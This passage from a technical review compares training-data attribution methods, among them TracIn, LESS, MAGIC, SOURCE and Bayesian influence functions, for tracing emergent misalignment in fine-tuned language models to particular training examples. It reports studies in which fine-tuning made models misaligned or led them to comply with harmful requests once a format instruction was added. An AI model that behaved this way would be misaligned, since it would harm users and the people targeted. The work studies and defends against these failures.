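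FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, adds in its summary of *Concept Influence* that training on only the top 10–20% of the data could give a more evil model than training on all of it. Half of the full dataset is harmless and dilutes the rest, so reliably selecting bad examples might have the same effect, even without identifying the worst ones. Paulo and colleagues' datasets contain only bad examples, so they are a cleaner test of whether a method can identify the worst.

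Both teams' results show that finished-model scores pick out examples that matter. But neither team ran the same retraining test with scores from the starting model, so the results can't show that the scores had to come from the finished model. The most direct support for that is still the rise in AUC that Reddy and colleagues found in Mistral after training, though they did not check it by retraining.

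### Scores from another run or another model

If scores are only available after training, it matters whether they hold for the next run. Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different seeds and found that the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The removal experiments depend on this stability, since they apply scores from a finished run to new runs with several seeds and data orders. Scores from one run should therefore be useful for another run of the same model on the same data.

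Agreement between models is much weaker. On car advice, most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative, so one model's most influential examples tended to be among the other's least influential.

Correlations between estimates can mislead, so the team also retrained OLMo on data filtered with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. These scores were still somewhat informative, but filtering with them generally changed misalignment less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when the team trained Qwen or Llama. For both, the best scores from another model sometimes came from a different family.

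SafeTulu transferred better, with scores from a small Qwen model improving Llama and Olmo. The task may explain the difference. SafeTulu removed refusal-weakening data from a broad mixture, and different models might well agree on which data that is. Ranking thousands of examples that are all bad career advice requires finer distinctions, which seem to depend more on the model.

Even within one model, the scores are harder to carry over than the ranking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does not compare influence scores across checkpoints, because each score describes a small change around one particular set of weights. With LoRA, different seeds also start the adapter in different random directions. A cutoff such as "remove everything above 0.1" may therefore mean different things in two runs, while at least some evidence supports reusing a rule such as "remove the top 20%".

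### Answers from the finished model, activations from the starting one

The argument for the finished model conflates its answers with its weights. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) separates the two in a study of OLMo 2 7B, which went through instruction tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. For the DPO stage, the starting model is the instruction-tuned checkpoint and the finished model is the one after DPO.

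DPO unintentionally made the finished model comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction about format. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the AI interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the study, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The finished model always refused this request on its own, but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". The starting model refused either way. Across 120 real user prompts of this type, the finished model responded harmfully 7.6% of the time.

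To trace the effect, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which only the finished model complied, and only with the added instruction. They fed both models' responses to the starting model and recorded its average activations at layer 20, written $\bar a_0$ below. They treated the accepted and rejected responses in each training pair $d$ in the same way:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a_0(p, r_{\text{finished}}) - \bar a_0(p, r_{\text{starting}}), \qquad v_d = \bar a_0(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a_0(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

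The probe is the average of the 150 behaviour vectors, and each pair's score is the cosine between $v_d$ and the probe. So every activation comes from the starting model, but the finished model generated the harmful responses used to build the probe.

The researchers then removed the top-scoring pairs from the dataset of 378,341 and reran all of DPO. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with an AI toxicity judge and, separately, with a version of LESS that took gradients at several checkpoints of a LoRA model trained on 5% of the data. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful, which was 7.63% with nothing removed.

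| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | AI judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected by the probe cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs, so that training favoured refusal, cut harmful responses by 78%, though the model's score on school maths fell from 72.5% to about 68%. Once the probe was built, scoring the dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

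The ranking of the methods is less certain than the reductions. Random removal gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than the reported margins of about half a point allow for, probably because those margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. At 3,000 pairs, the probe did worse than both alternatives. The LESS scores came from a short warm-up run, so beating them is not evidence about gradients on the fully trained model.

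Xiao and Aranguri also tried a probe that used the finished model's activations for the harmful responses. Its direction was close to the original probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the layer. But when they added each probe to the starting model's activations to make the model more compliant, the original raised harmful responses to 29% and the alternative only to 19%. This test somewhat favours the original, which was built entirely from the starting model's activations. They did not filter data with the alternative.

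Still, the result weakens the argument about weights. Researchers needed the finished model to find out what had gone wrong and to write the target responses, but they could trace the behaviour to data without using its weights. Pushing the starting model in one direction was enough to bring the behaviour out, so that model could already represent the behaviour before it had learned to produce it.

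This may not extend well to emergent misalignment. The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused, which is close to the behaviour itself. In emergent misalignment, the training data can be much further from the behaviour, as when a model trained on insecure code praises Nazis.

### When removing the top-scored data changes nothing

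Rosser and Lee reported on the Alignment Forum in 2026 that the same approach mostly failed on a broad fine-tuning mix. They trained a LoRA adapter for OLMo 3 7B, taken before its instruction tuning, on about 25,000 documents from the model's official fine-tuning data. They picked seven behaviours that became more common after training, such as refusing harmful requests, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents using an AI judge, a probe, changes in activations, and EK-FAC, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

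Except for refusal, removing documents by ranking generally worked no better than removing them at random. The phrase about feelings is the most surprising case. Only about 0.2% of the documents contain anything like it, yet removing 10% of the documents by any of the rankings didn't make the model use it less.

Rosser and Lee then trained only on coding problems, and most of the behaviours still appeared, though refusal did not. Their best guess is that the model had already learned an assistant character in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any chat data brings out this character and its behaviours. If so, no particular documents are responsible, and a better scoring method would not find any. The failure doesn't count against finished-model gradients in particular, since the other methods also failed.

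Emergent misalignment might have been similar, because it too may involve a character the model already knows. Rosser and Lee used it as a control to check that their methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest and retrained the model.

| Method | Finance examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
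|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |

The control worked, since some methods removed all or nearly all of the misalignment, though EK-FAC was not among them. Each rate comes from at most 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

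This result doesn't fit well with the case for finished-model gradients. The size of the cut explains part of it. Removing half of a dataset that is half bad tests whether a method can separate good examples from bad ones, and the cut reaches the middle of the ranking, where Paulo and colleagues' EK-FAC scores also made most of their mistakes. But the size of the cut can't explain all of it, because ranking by activation changes removed fewer finance examples than EK-FAC did and left half as much misalignment. EK-FAC therefore seems to have left in some of the more harmful examples, the opposite of what it did for Paulo and colleagues.

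The choice of target could explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. Rosser and Lee describe no such contrast for EK-FAC, and He and colleagues' score picked the wrong examples when they left out the safe answers. Running EK-FAC on the finance mixture with and without the contrast would show whether the target was the problem.

### The price of waiting

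A developer who scores data this way has to complete a training run before getting any scores. The scores are also slow to compute if they use a Hessian. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC computation took about two hours on eight H200 processors for 25,000 documents. Influence functions took Kowal and colleagues 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds for the simplest filter based on a concept direction. Retraining to check the scores requires further compute, and it used most of Rosser and Lee's time and budget.

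The requirements for scoring data on the finished model are a bigger drawback than the financial cost. The misaligned model has to exist first, which is what screening is meant to prevent, and someone has to notice that it is misaligned to collect the target answers. They might not. A developer who asked Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model, trained on educational insecure code, only the standard questions would have had almost no misaligned answers to trace.

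## The case for summing influence over checkpoints

Scores on the starting and finished models leave out most of the learning, which happens in between. Researchers usually save checkpoints during training, so they can compute gradient similarity at several of them and add up the results. TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues, does this. Hammoudeh and Lowd class it as a dynamic estimator because it follows the training process, whereas a static estimator such as the influence function uses only the final weights.

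### From loss changes to a sum

TracIn begins from an idealised score. Suppose training takes one example at a time. Each step changes the target loss a little, and the idealised score credits that change to the example in the step. The influence of $z$ is the total fall in target loss over all the steps that use it:

$$\text{Ideal}(z, T) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[ L_T(\theta_t) - L_T(\theta_{t+1}) \big]$$

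Adding this up over all the examples counts every step once. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves only the first and the last:

$$\sum_z \text{Ideal}(z, T) = L_T(\theta_0) - L_T(\theta_N)$$

The scores therefore divide the whole change in target loss among the examples. Scores based on removing one example at a time don't add up to the whole change. With data as redundant as Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice data, nearly every example would score close to zero under removal, even though the examples matter together. The idealised score instead credits each example with the fall in loss at its own steps, but it doesn't predict what removing the example would do.

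The idealised score is impractical because it requires measuring the target loss before and after every step. It also breaks down for batches, since there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its members. The one-step approximation solves the second problem, because the batch enters it only through the batch gradient. That gradient is just the average of the members' gradients, so each member gets its own share. With $B_t$ for the batch at step $t$ and $b$ for the batch size, the score becomes

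$$\text{TracIn}(z, T) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla L_T(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

This still needs the weights at every step that uses $z$. The practical version replaces them with the weights at the next saved checkpoint. It assumes that training uses each example once between one checkpoint and the next, at a constant learning rate. With $k$ checkpoints, and leaving out the constant $1/b$, that gives

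$$\text{TracInCP}(z, T) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L_T(\theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z)$$

### What the derivation assumes

Summing over checkpoints requires gradients to stay roughly constant only from one checkpoint to the next, whereas scoring on the starting model requires this for the whole run. With few checkpoints, gradients may still change too much between them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that relying on selected checkpoints can make TracIn less accurate.

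The formula also fits training with several passes over the data better than it fits many emergent-misalignment experiments. Paulo and colleagues made a single pass. Taken literally, the formula would then use one checkpoint, at the end, and the sum would just be the dot product on the finished model. Adding checkpoints within the pass means scoring an example at moments when training wasn't using it. Pruthi and colleagues suggest interpreting the resulting sum as an estimate of the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at every checkpoint.

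For a single pass over the data, an example's average effect across data orders is arguably a better measure than its step-by-step score, which depends on where the shuffle happened to place the example. A developer planning another run, with the data in a new order, would rather know the average effect. Interpreting the score as an average also makes it reasonable to score examples that were never in the training set.

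The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form with other optimisers, such as Adam, but later results suggest that the choice of optimiser matters a lot.

### How Pruthi and colleagues tested it

Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained a network on the correct labels, then changed the labels of 10% of the images to the wrong class that the network rated most likely. After training on the corrupted data, they ranked the images by self-influence, the score an image gets when it is also the target. Mislabelled images should rank near the top because they are outliers, so the model learns their labels mostly from the images themselves.

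Summing influence over nine checkpoints, using only last-layer gradients, put more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of the ranking. Influence functions and representer points put fewer than half of them there. Weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate.

This test gives only limited evidence that a method can trace emergent misalignment, because tracing requires linking one example to a different one, and the test doesn't check that. When the target and the training example are the same, their dot product is the squared length of one gradient, so a method can pass by finding examples whose gradients stay large.

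The CIFAR-10 results support using several checkpoints. At the 30th checkpoint, the top of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs, and at the 150th it contained more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. A score from one checkpoint would favour examples from the classes the model was learning at that point.

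### A constructed example

The following case is invented, and simple enough to solve by hand. A model has three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its tendency to misbehave is $ab + 0.1c$. It has two training examples, A and B. Example A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$, so training on it pushes $ab$ towards 1. Example B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - c)^2$, so training on it pushes $c$ towards 1. The model starts at $a = b = 0.1$ and $c = 0$, and trains on both examples together by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

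By the end of training, A has raised the behaviour by 0.99 and B by 0.1. The two examples share no weights, so leaving one out of training would remove only the amount it added, and A's true effect is therefore about ten times B's.

The dot-product score is the rate at which training on an example raises the behaviour at a given moment:

$$s(A) = (1 - ab)(a^2 + b^2), \qquad s(B) = 0.1\,(1 - c)$$

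| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start ($a = b = 0.1$) | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Middle ($a = b = 0.7$) | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| End ($a = b = 0.99$) | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Start + end | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Start + middle + end | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| True effect | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A learns slowly at first because $a$ and $b$ are multiplied together, so each changes at a rate proportional to the other. While both are small, both barely change. As they grow, each speeds up the other's growth until $ab$ gets close to 1. A LoRA adapter has a similar structure because it is a product of two matrices.

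On the starting model, B scores five times as high as A. Adding the last checkpoint doesn't correct the ranking, because by then the model has little left to learn from A, but adding the middle checkpoint does. A sum over every instant of the run, weighted by duration, would equal the true effects.

The last checkpoint alone also ranks A first, by 0.039 to 0.001, but adding the start score puts B ahead. A sum over badly chosen checkpoints can therefore give a worse ranking than one of those checkpoints alone.

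Part of the error at the start comes from the lengths of the gradients, which are 0.14 for A and 1 for B. Cosine similarity removes this difference and ranks A first from the start, with 0.82 against 0.58 for B. But if the behaviour were $ab + 0.2c$, cosine similarity at the start would rank B first, with 0.82 against 0.58 for A, even though A's true effect would still be about five times B's.

### Where to place the checkpoints

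Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and taking more of them where it falls faster. They advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when gradients are so small that they add little. They also warn that using only the final model could give noisy results.

They checked part of this on a digit-recognition network small enough for them to compute the step-by-step score. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed with it better than scores from the last checkpoint. Adding more checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they were taken while the loss was falling quickly rather than at even intervals.

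For emergent misalignment, the target loss is probably a better guide to placing checkpoints than the training loss. In the constructed example, training loss falls fastest at the very start, about four times as fast as in the middle, because B is quick to learn, but the behaviour rises fastest in the middle. Placing checkpoints by training loss would cluster them near the start and overrate B. Something similar could happen with a real model that learned to write insecure code early and only later began to misbehave elsewhere.

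In the constructed example, a third checkpoint anywhere from about a fifth of the way through the run almost to the end would put A first. If $a$ and $b$ started closer to zero, the slow stretch would be longer, and the checkpoint would have to fall within a smaller share of the run. Placement matters more when the change is more abrupt. Four evenly spaced checkpoints in Paulo and colleagues' run would be about 92 updates apart, so if misalignment arose within 30 updates, all four could miss it.

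Even with good placement, opposite effects early and late in the run can still cancel in the sum.

### LESS: a short warm-up run and Adam updates

Checkpoints depend on which data the model trained on, so a developer who wants to use them to choose training data faces a circular problem. *LESS* avoids this with its warm-up run, which makes four passes over a random 5% of the data and saves a checkpoint after each. *LESS* then uses these checkpoints to score the whole dataset.

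The warm-up run also provides Adam's running averages of past gradients, which the method needs to calculate $\Gamma(z, \theta_i)$, the Adam update for each training example. The score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \, \cos\big(\nabla L_T(\theta_i), \, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$. As in He and colleagues' score, normalising the gradients stops short answers from dominating. The cost is that the scores no longer add up to the change in loss.

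The main experiments used about 270,000 instruction examples and three benchmarks, which test general knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning. For each benchmark, the researchers selected the top-scoring 5% of the examples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. The table shows the average result across the three benchmarks.

| How the 5% was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
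| Gradients from the starting model | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5%, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on 5%, four checkpoints | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25% | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on all the data | 50.5 |

Selecting data with the starting model's gradients was hardly better than selecting it at random, but this test also used raw gradients instead of Adam updates. The comparison between one checkpoint and four doesn't have this confound, so it is better evidence for summing. The researchers suspect that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning, which would explain both results.

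Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them took 17.7 GB. After that, selecting data for a new target takes less than a minute. However, the warm-up run has to train on some of the data before it can help screen the rest.

These benchmarks measure ordinary capabilities. The closest result on harmful behaviour is from Xiao and Aranguri's preference-training study, where how LESS ranked against the other methods changed with the number of pairs removed.

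### How later steps change an example's effect

TracIn and LESS credit an example with its immediate effect on the target. Later training can undo that effect or build on it. Suppose training leaves $z$ out of step $t$ but otherwise continues as before. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse a method called SGD-influence, which estimates the resulting rise in the final target loss as

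$$\eta_t \, \nabla L_T(\theta_N)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{u=t+1}^{N-1} (I - \eta_u H_u) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $H_u$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $u$. Leaving out $z$ displaces the weights slightly. Each later step then multiplies the displacement by $I - \eta_u H_u$. In directions where the loss curves upwards, this shrinks the displacement, because later steps correct it. Where the loss curves downwards, the displacement grows. TracIn leaves out the product and takes the target gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end.

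The formula is for plain gradient descent, so Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They checked both by leaving one example out of one step, completing the run and measuring the final loss. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on Alpaca, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.33 across learning rates for the original formula, and from 0.28 to 0.67 for the AdamW version. For GPT-2, the AdamW version raised it from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84. They did not test TracIn, which also assumes plain gradient descent.

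Even the AdamW version became less accurate at higher learning rates and when more training followed the omitted example. On small image networks, it ranked examples in the last few batches almost perfectly but those in early batches much less well, which limits its use for predicting the eventual effect of early training data.

It also means that tracking an effect over more training steps isn't always better. Deng and colleagues chose training data during a run by estimating each candidate's effect a few steps ahead (only two for Llama). This worked as well as or better than scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining.

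### SOURCE: dividing the run into segments

Multiplying Hessians for every training step takes a lot of computation. SOURCE, a method from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as constant within each. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), this takes much less computation than differentiating through the whole run.

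The effect of this simplification is easiest to see in one direction, with curvature $h$ and a constant gradient $g$. Over a segment of $K$ steps, the contributions form a geometric series:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \eta (1 - \eta h)^j \, g = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta h)^K}{h} \, g$$

When the curvature is small or the segment is short, the right-hand side is close to $\eta K g$, which is what adding up plain gradient steps gives. When the curvature is large and the segment is long, it approaches $g/h$, the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the classical influence function. SOURCE therefore behaves like TracIn in directions where the model is still learning and like an influence function in directions where it has converged.

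SOURCE's developers report that it outperformed existing methods, especially on models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Both conditions apply to a short fine-tuning run on an instruction-tuned model. But SOURCE takes a lot of computation. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) left it out of a comparison in *MathaMAGICal* because it exceeded their computing budget, even though the models had at most 152 million parameters. SOURCE also assumes that gradients stay constant within each segment, which an abrupt transition would violate, so segment boundaries need to be chosen as carefully as checkpoints.

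### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these approximations by calculating the derivative of the final result with respect to the training data. They give each example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss: 1 if the example is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't. The target loss after training is then a function $f$ of all the weights, and the predicted loss after removing a set of examples $S$ is

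$$f(\text{without } S) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The algorithm finds the derivatives, called a metagradient, by going backwards through training from the last step. At each step it restores the model's weights and Adam's running averages, works out how the final loss depends on them, and adds the contribution of the examples in that batch. This accounts for the optimiser and for all the training after an example's step. The one remaining approximation is the assumption that removing an example has the same effect, scaled up, as slightly reducing its weight.

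Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data. Existing methods, including EK-FAC, reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma.

EK-FAC can still be useful for finding harmful data. Random 1% subsets tend to be similar, so it is hard to predict which subset's removal will raise a loss slightly more. Paulo and colleagues needed only a rough ranking to get large differences between its top and bottom.

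For one target, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The target can be the average loss on a set of misaligned answers, so tracing one behaviour takes only one such calculation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that the resulting metagradient gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data. However, tracing many answers separately requires a calculation for each one.

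The predictions become less accurate as the share of data removed grows from 1% towards 20%, the size of Paulo and colleagues' cuts. The retrained models also used the same random seed and data order as the original, so the 0.97 describes predictions about one particular run. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights, and in many standard set-ups it doesn't. Training might well not respond smoothly in a run where misalignment appears suddenly, if a small change in the data can change when the transition happens or prevent it.

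### Longer runs and new seeds

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on models that acquire a skill partway through training. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic and tested them on 200 problems that required a sequence of operations missing from the training data.

On a model with 86 million parameters, derivatives taken through the full run of 30,518 steps grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22, no better than chance. Over 100-step windows on a model with 152 million parameters, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99, with the lowest in the window where the skill was just appearing.

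Overflow should be less of a concern in a short fine-tuning run, because at the same rate of growth the derivatives would grow by a factor of only about 4 to 6 over 370 updates. Accuracy is harder to predict. In one experiment on the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the window was extended to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so the longer window may not be the cause.

Lee and colleagues also tried a dot product at a single checkpoint. Its correlation with retraining was near zero, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99 on the same subsets. This counts against relying on one checkpoint, but it doesn't test a sum over several. Some researchers use the name TracIn for single-checkpoint scores, so a poor result for "TracIn" may not apply to the sum.

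Accuracy within one run did not carry over to others. When the team changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text correlated with the original rankings at only −0.01 to 0.09. Paulo and colleagues' rankings were much more stable across seeds, perhaps because all their runs began from the same instruction-tuned model.

Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable and held up when the seed and settings changed. For example, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A developer choosing data for the next run may therefore find a rough score for a group of examples more useful than an exact score for each example in the last run.

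## The case for scoring each stage of training separately

A checkpoint sum gives each example one score for the whole run, so it can't show whether the example mattered early or late, or whether its effect changed direction during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, propose keeping the scores from different stages separate. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who tested MAGIC.) They argue that neural networks learn in stages, and that an example that helps at one stage can hinder learning at the next.

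Measuring gradient similarity at several checkpoints would be enough to score stages separately. Lee and Smith's team instead uses the Bayesian influence function, because there is a theory of when that influence should change.

### The Bayesian influence function

A checkpoint halfway through a run is unlikely to meet the classical influence function's two conditions, a minimum of the loss and an invertible Hessian. The Bayesian version considers a whole distribution of weights, in which weights with a lower training loss are more probable:

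$$p(\theta) \propto \varphi(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i \, \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a prior distribution, and $\beta_i$ is the importance of example $z_i$, normally 1. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the average target loss changes as the importance of $z$ goes up. Taking the derivative gives a covariance:

$$\text{BIF}(z, T) = \frac{\partial \, \mathbb{E}[L_T(\theta)]}{\partial \beta_z} = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell(\theta, z), \, L_T(\theta)\big)$$

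Raising $\beta_z$ lowers the probability of weights that give $z$ a high loss. If those weights also tend to give the target a high loss, the average target loss falls. The formula has no second derivatives, so there is no Hessian to invert.

A negative value means that $z$ supports the behaviour. The numbers below are the covariance itself, without the minus sign, so a positive value means support, as it does for gradient similarity.

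*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to one checkpoint $\theta_t$ by replacing the prior with a penalty, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2$, that keeps the weights nearby. A sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes small gradient steps on the training data, adding random noise and a pull back towards $\theta_t$ each time. It records the loss on $z$ and on the target along the way, and the score is the covariance between these two losses.

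For small movements of the weights around a minimum, this covariance is close to

$$\nabla L_T^{\top} (H + \gamma I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed training loss. That is the classical influence function with the usual constant added to the diagonal. When $\gamma$ is much larger than the curvature, it reduces to the plain dot product of the gradients, divided by $\gamma$. A weaker pull lets the score take in curvature and more distant weights.

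The theory is more appealing than the results on language models so far. Kreer and colleagues found that the Bayesian score roughly matched EK-FAC at predicting the results of retraining on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. The average correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.110 for the Bayesian score, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.221 for EK-FAC. All three are weak, and the Bayesian score's 0.110 was its best result from a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute the Bayesian score's weak result to its sampler, which they expect to improve.

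The computation required is a further obstacle. Each recorded step requires a forward pass over every example to be scored. With 2,000 steps, the number in Kreer and colleagues' speed tests, scoring Paulo and colleagues' 5,900 examples would take 11.8 million forward passes per checkpoint, 2,000 times as many as the training run. Gradient similarity needs one forward and one backward pass per example.

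### Why influence could peak or change sign

Lee and Smith's team take their predictions from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose loss has no single, well-defined minimum. In this theory, a solution's probability depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is. The penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples $n$, while the benefit of a better fit grows with $n$. A simple solution can therefore be more probable at first, until $n$ is large enough to favor a complex one that fits better.

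The switch can be fast. Suppose the complex solution's average loss is 0.01 lower than the simpler one's and its complexity is 5 higher, in the theory's units. After $n$ examples, the log-odds in its favour are, to leading order, $0.01n - 5\ln n$. The complex solution's probability rises from 10% to 90% as $n$ grows from about 3,920 to 4,420.

Call the old solution $U$ and the new one $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ that add up to 1. The covariance splits into two parts:

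$$\text{Cov} = \underbrace{\pi_U \text{Cov}_U + \pi_V \text{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V \, \Delta_z \, \Delta_T}_{\text{between phases}}$$

$\Delta_z$ is the average loss on $z$ in phase $U$ minus the average loss on $z$ in phase $V$, and $\Delta_T$ is the same difference for the target. The within-phase part is the ordinary influence, averaged over the two phases. The between-phase part comes from shifting probability from one phase to the other. If $V$ fits $z$ better, increasing the weight on $z$ by a small $\varepsilon$ raises the probability of $V$ by about $\varepsilon \, \pi_U \pi_V \Delta_z$. Each unit of probability that moves to $V$ lowers the average target loss by $\Delta_T$.

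When one phase is nearly certain, a small push hardly changes their probabilities. The product $\pi_U \pi_V$ is largest, at 0.25, when the phases are equally likely.

Two invented examples, C and D, show how the sign can change. For C, the covariance is −0.1 within each phase, with $\Delta_z = 1$ and $\Delta_T = 2$. For D, the covariance is 0.1 within $U$ and −0.1 within $V$, and both phases fit D equally well, so $\Delta_z = 0$.

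| Probability of $V$ | Covariance for C | Covariance for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

C strongly supports the behaviour during the transition but appears to work slightly against it before and after. A developer who scored C only on the starting and finished models would be misled both times and miss that support. D never peaks, but its sign changes permanently, from supporting the behaviour in the old phase to opposing it in the new one.

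If the theory applies, the examples on which the two phases differ most will have the highest peaks. But the sampler has to visit both phases to measure this, and if the penalty holds it too close to one checkpoint, it may never reach the other phase. The score will then be missing the between-phase part.

### How "dog" first helps and later harms "sparrow"

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions by training a two-layer linear network to match eight living things with 15 features. The items form a hierarchy that splits first into animals and plants, then splits the animals into mammals and birds, and finally separates the individual species. Such a network learns the broadest distinction first. Because its output depends on a product of two layers, it learns each distinction slowly at first and then quickly, like example A in the earlier constructed case.

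While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it on "sparrow", since both are animals, and hurts it on "pine". Once the network starts separating mammals from birds, training on "dog" hurts it on "sparrow". Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the groups split.

The researchers checked the Bayesian scores by retraining the network without "dog" and tracking how the loss on the other items differed from the normal run. The differences followed a pattern similar to that of the scores, including the changes of sign. The team displayed the sampler settings whose scores correlated best with the retraining results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But an analytical solution for the network and the classical influence function with damping both gave the same pattern. The sign changes are therefore not specific to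 the Bayesian score, and gradient similarity at successive checkpoints might well show them too.

Leaving "dog" out from the beginning measures its accumulated effect up to each point in training, not its effect at that point alone. Another experiment tested timing more directly by removing data only during a short window. The loss changed most when the window covered the stage with the highest influence.

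### Brackets and repeated patterns in language models

The team then looked for the same effects in Pythia-14M as it learned from ordinary text. They sorted tokens (words or pieces of words) into classes by their role, such as opening brackets and quotation marks, closing ones, and word endings. At a series of public checkpoints, they computed the influence between tokens and averaged it for each pair of classes.

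Very early in training, training on opening marks helped the model predict closing marks, and vice versa. The effect soon reversed and grew steadily more negative as the model learned to tell them apart. "Dog" and "sparrow" show a similar pattern. The model may first learn what the two classes have in common, and then training on one makes the other harder to predict.

Averages over classes can hide opposite effects too. When Lee and colleagues divided the marks by type, opening and closing brackets of each type came to support each other as training went on for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. A developer who scores groups of training examples runs the same risk if a group mixes examples with different roles.

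Another class contained induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats later in the text. After seeing "A B", a transformer can predict B when A appears again, using attention components called induction heads. Influence between induction tokens began to grow at around 1,000 steps, kept growing for about 30,000 steps and then declined, in line with earlier findings on when Pythia models develop these heads.

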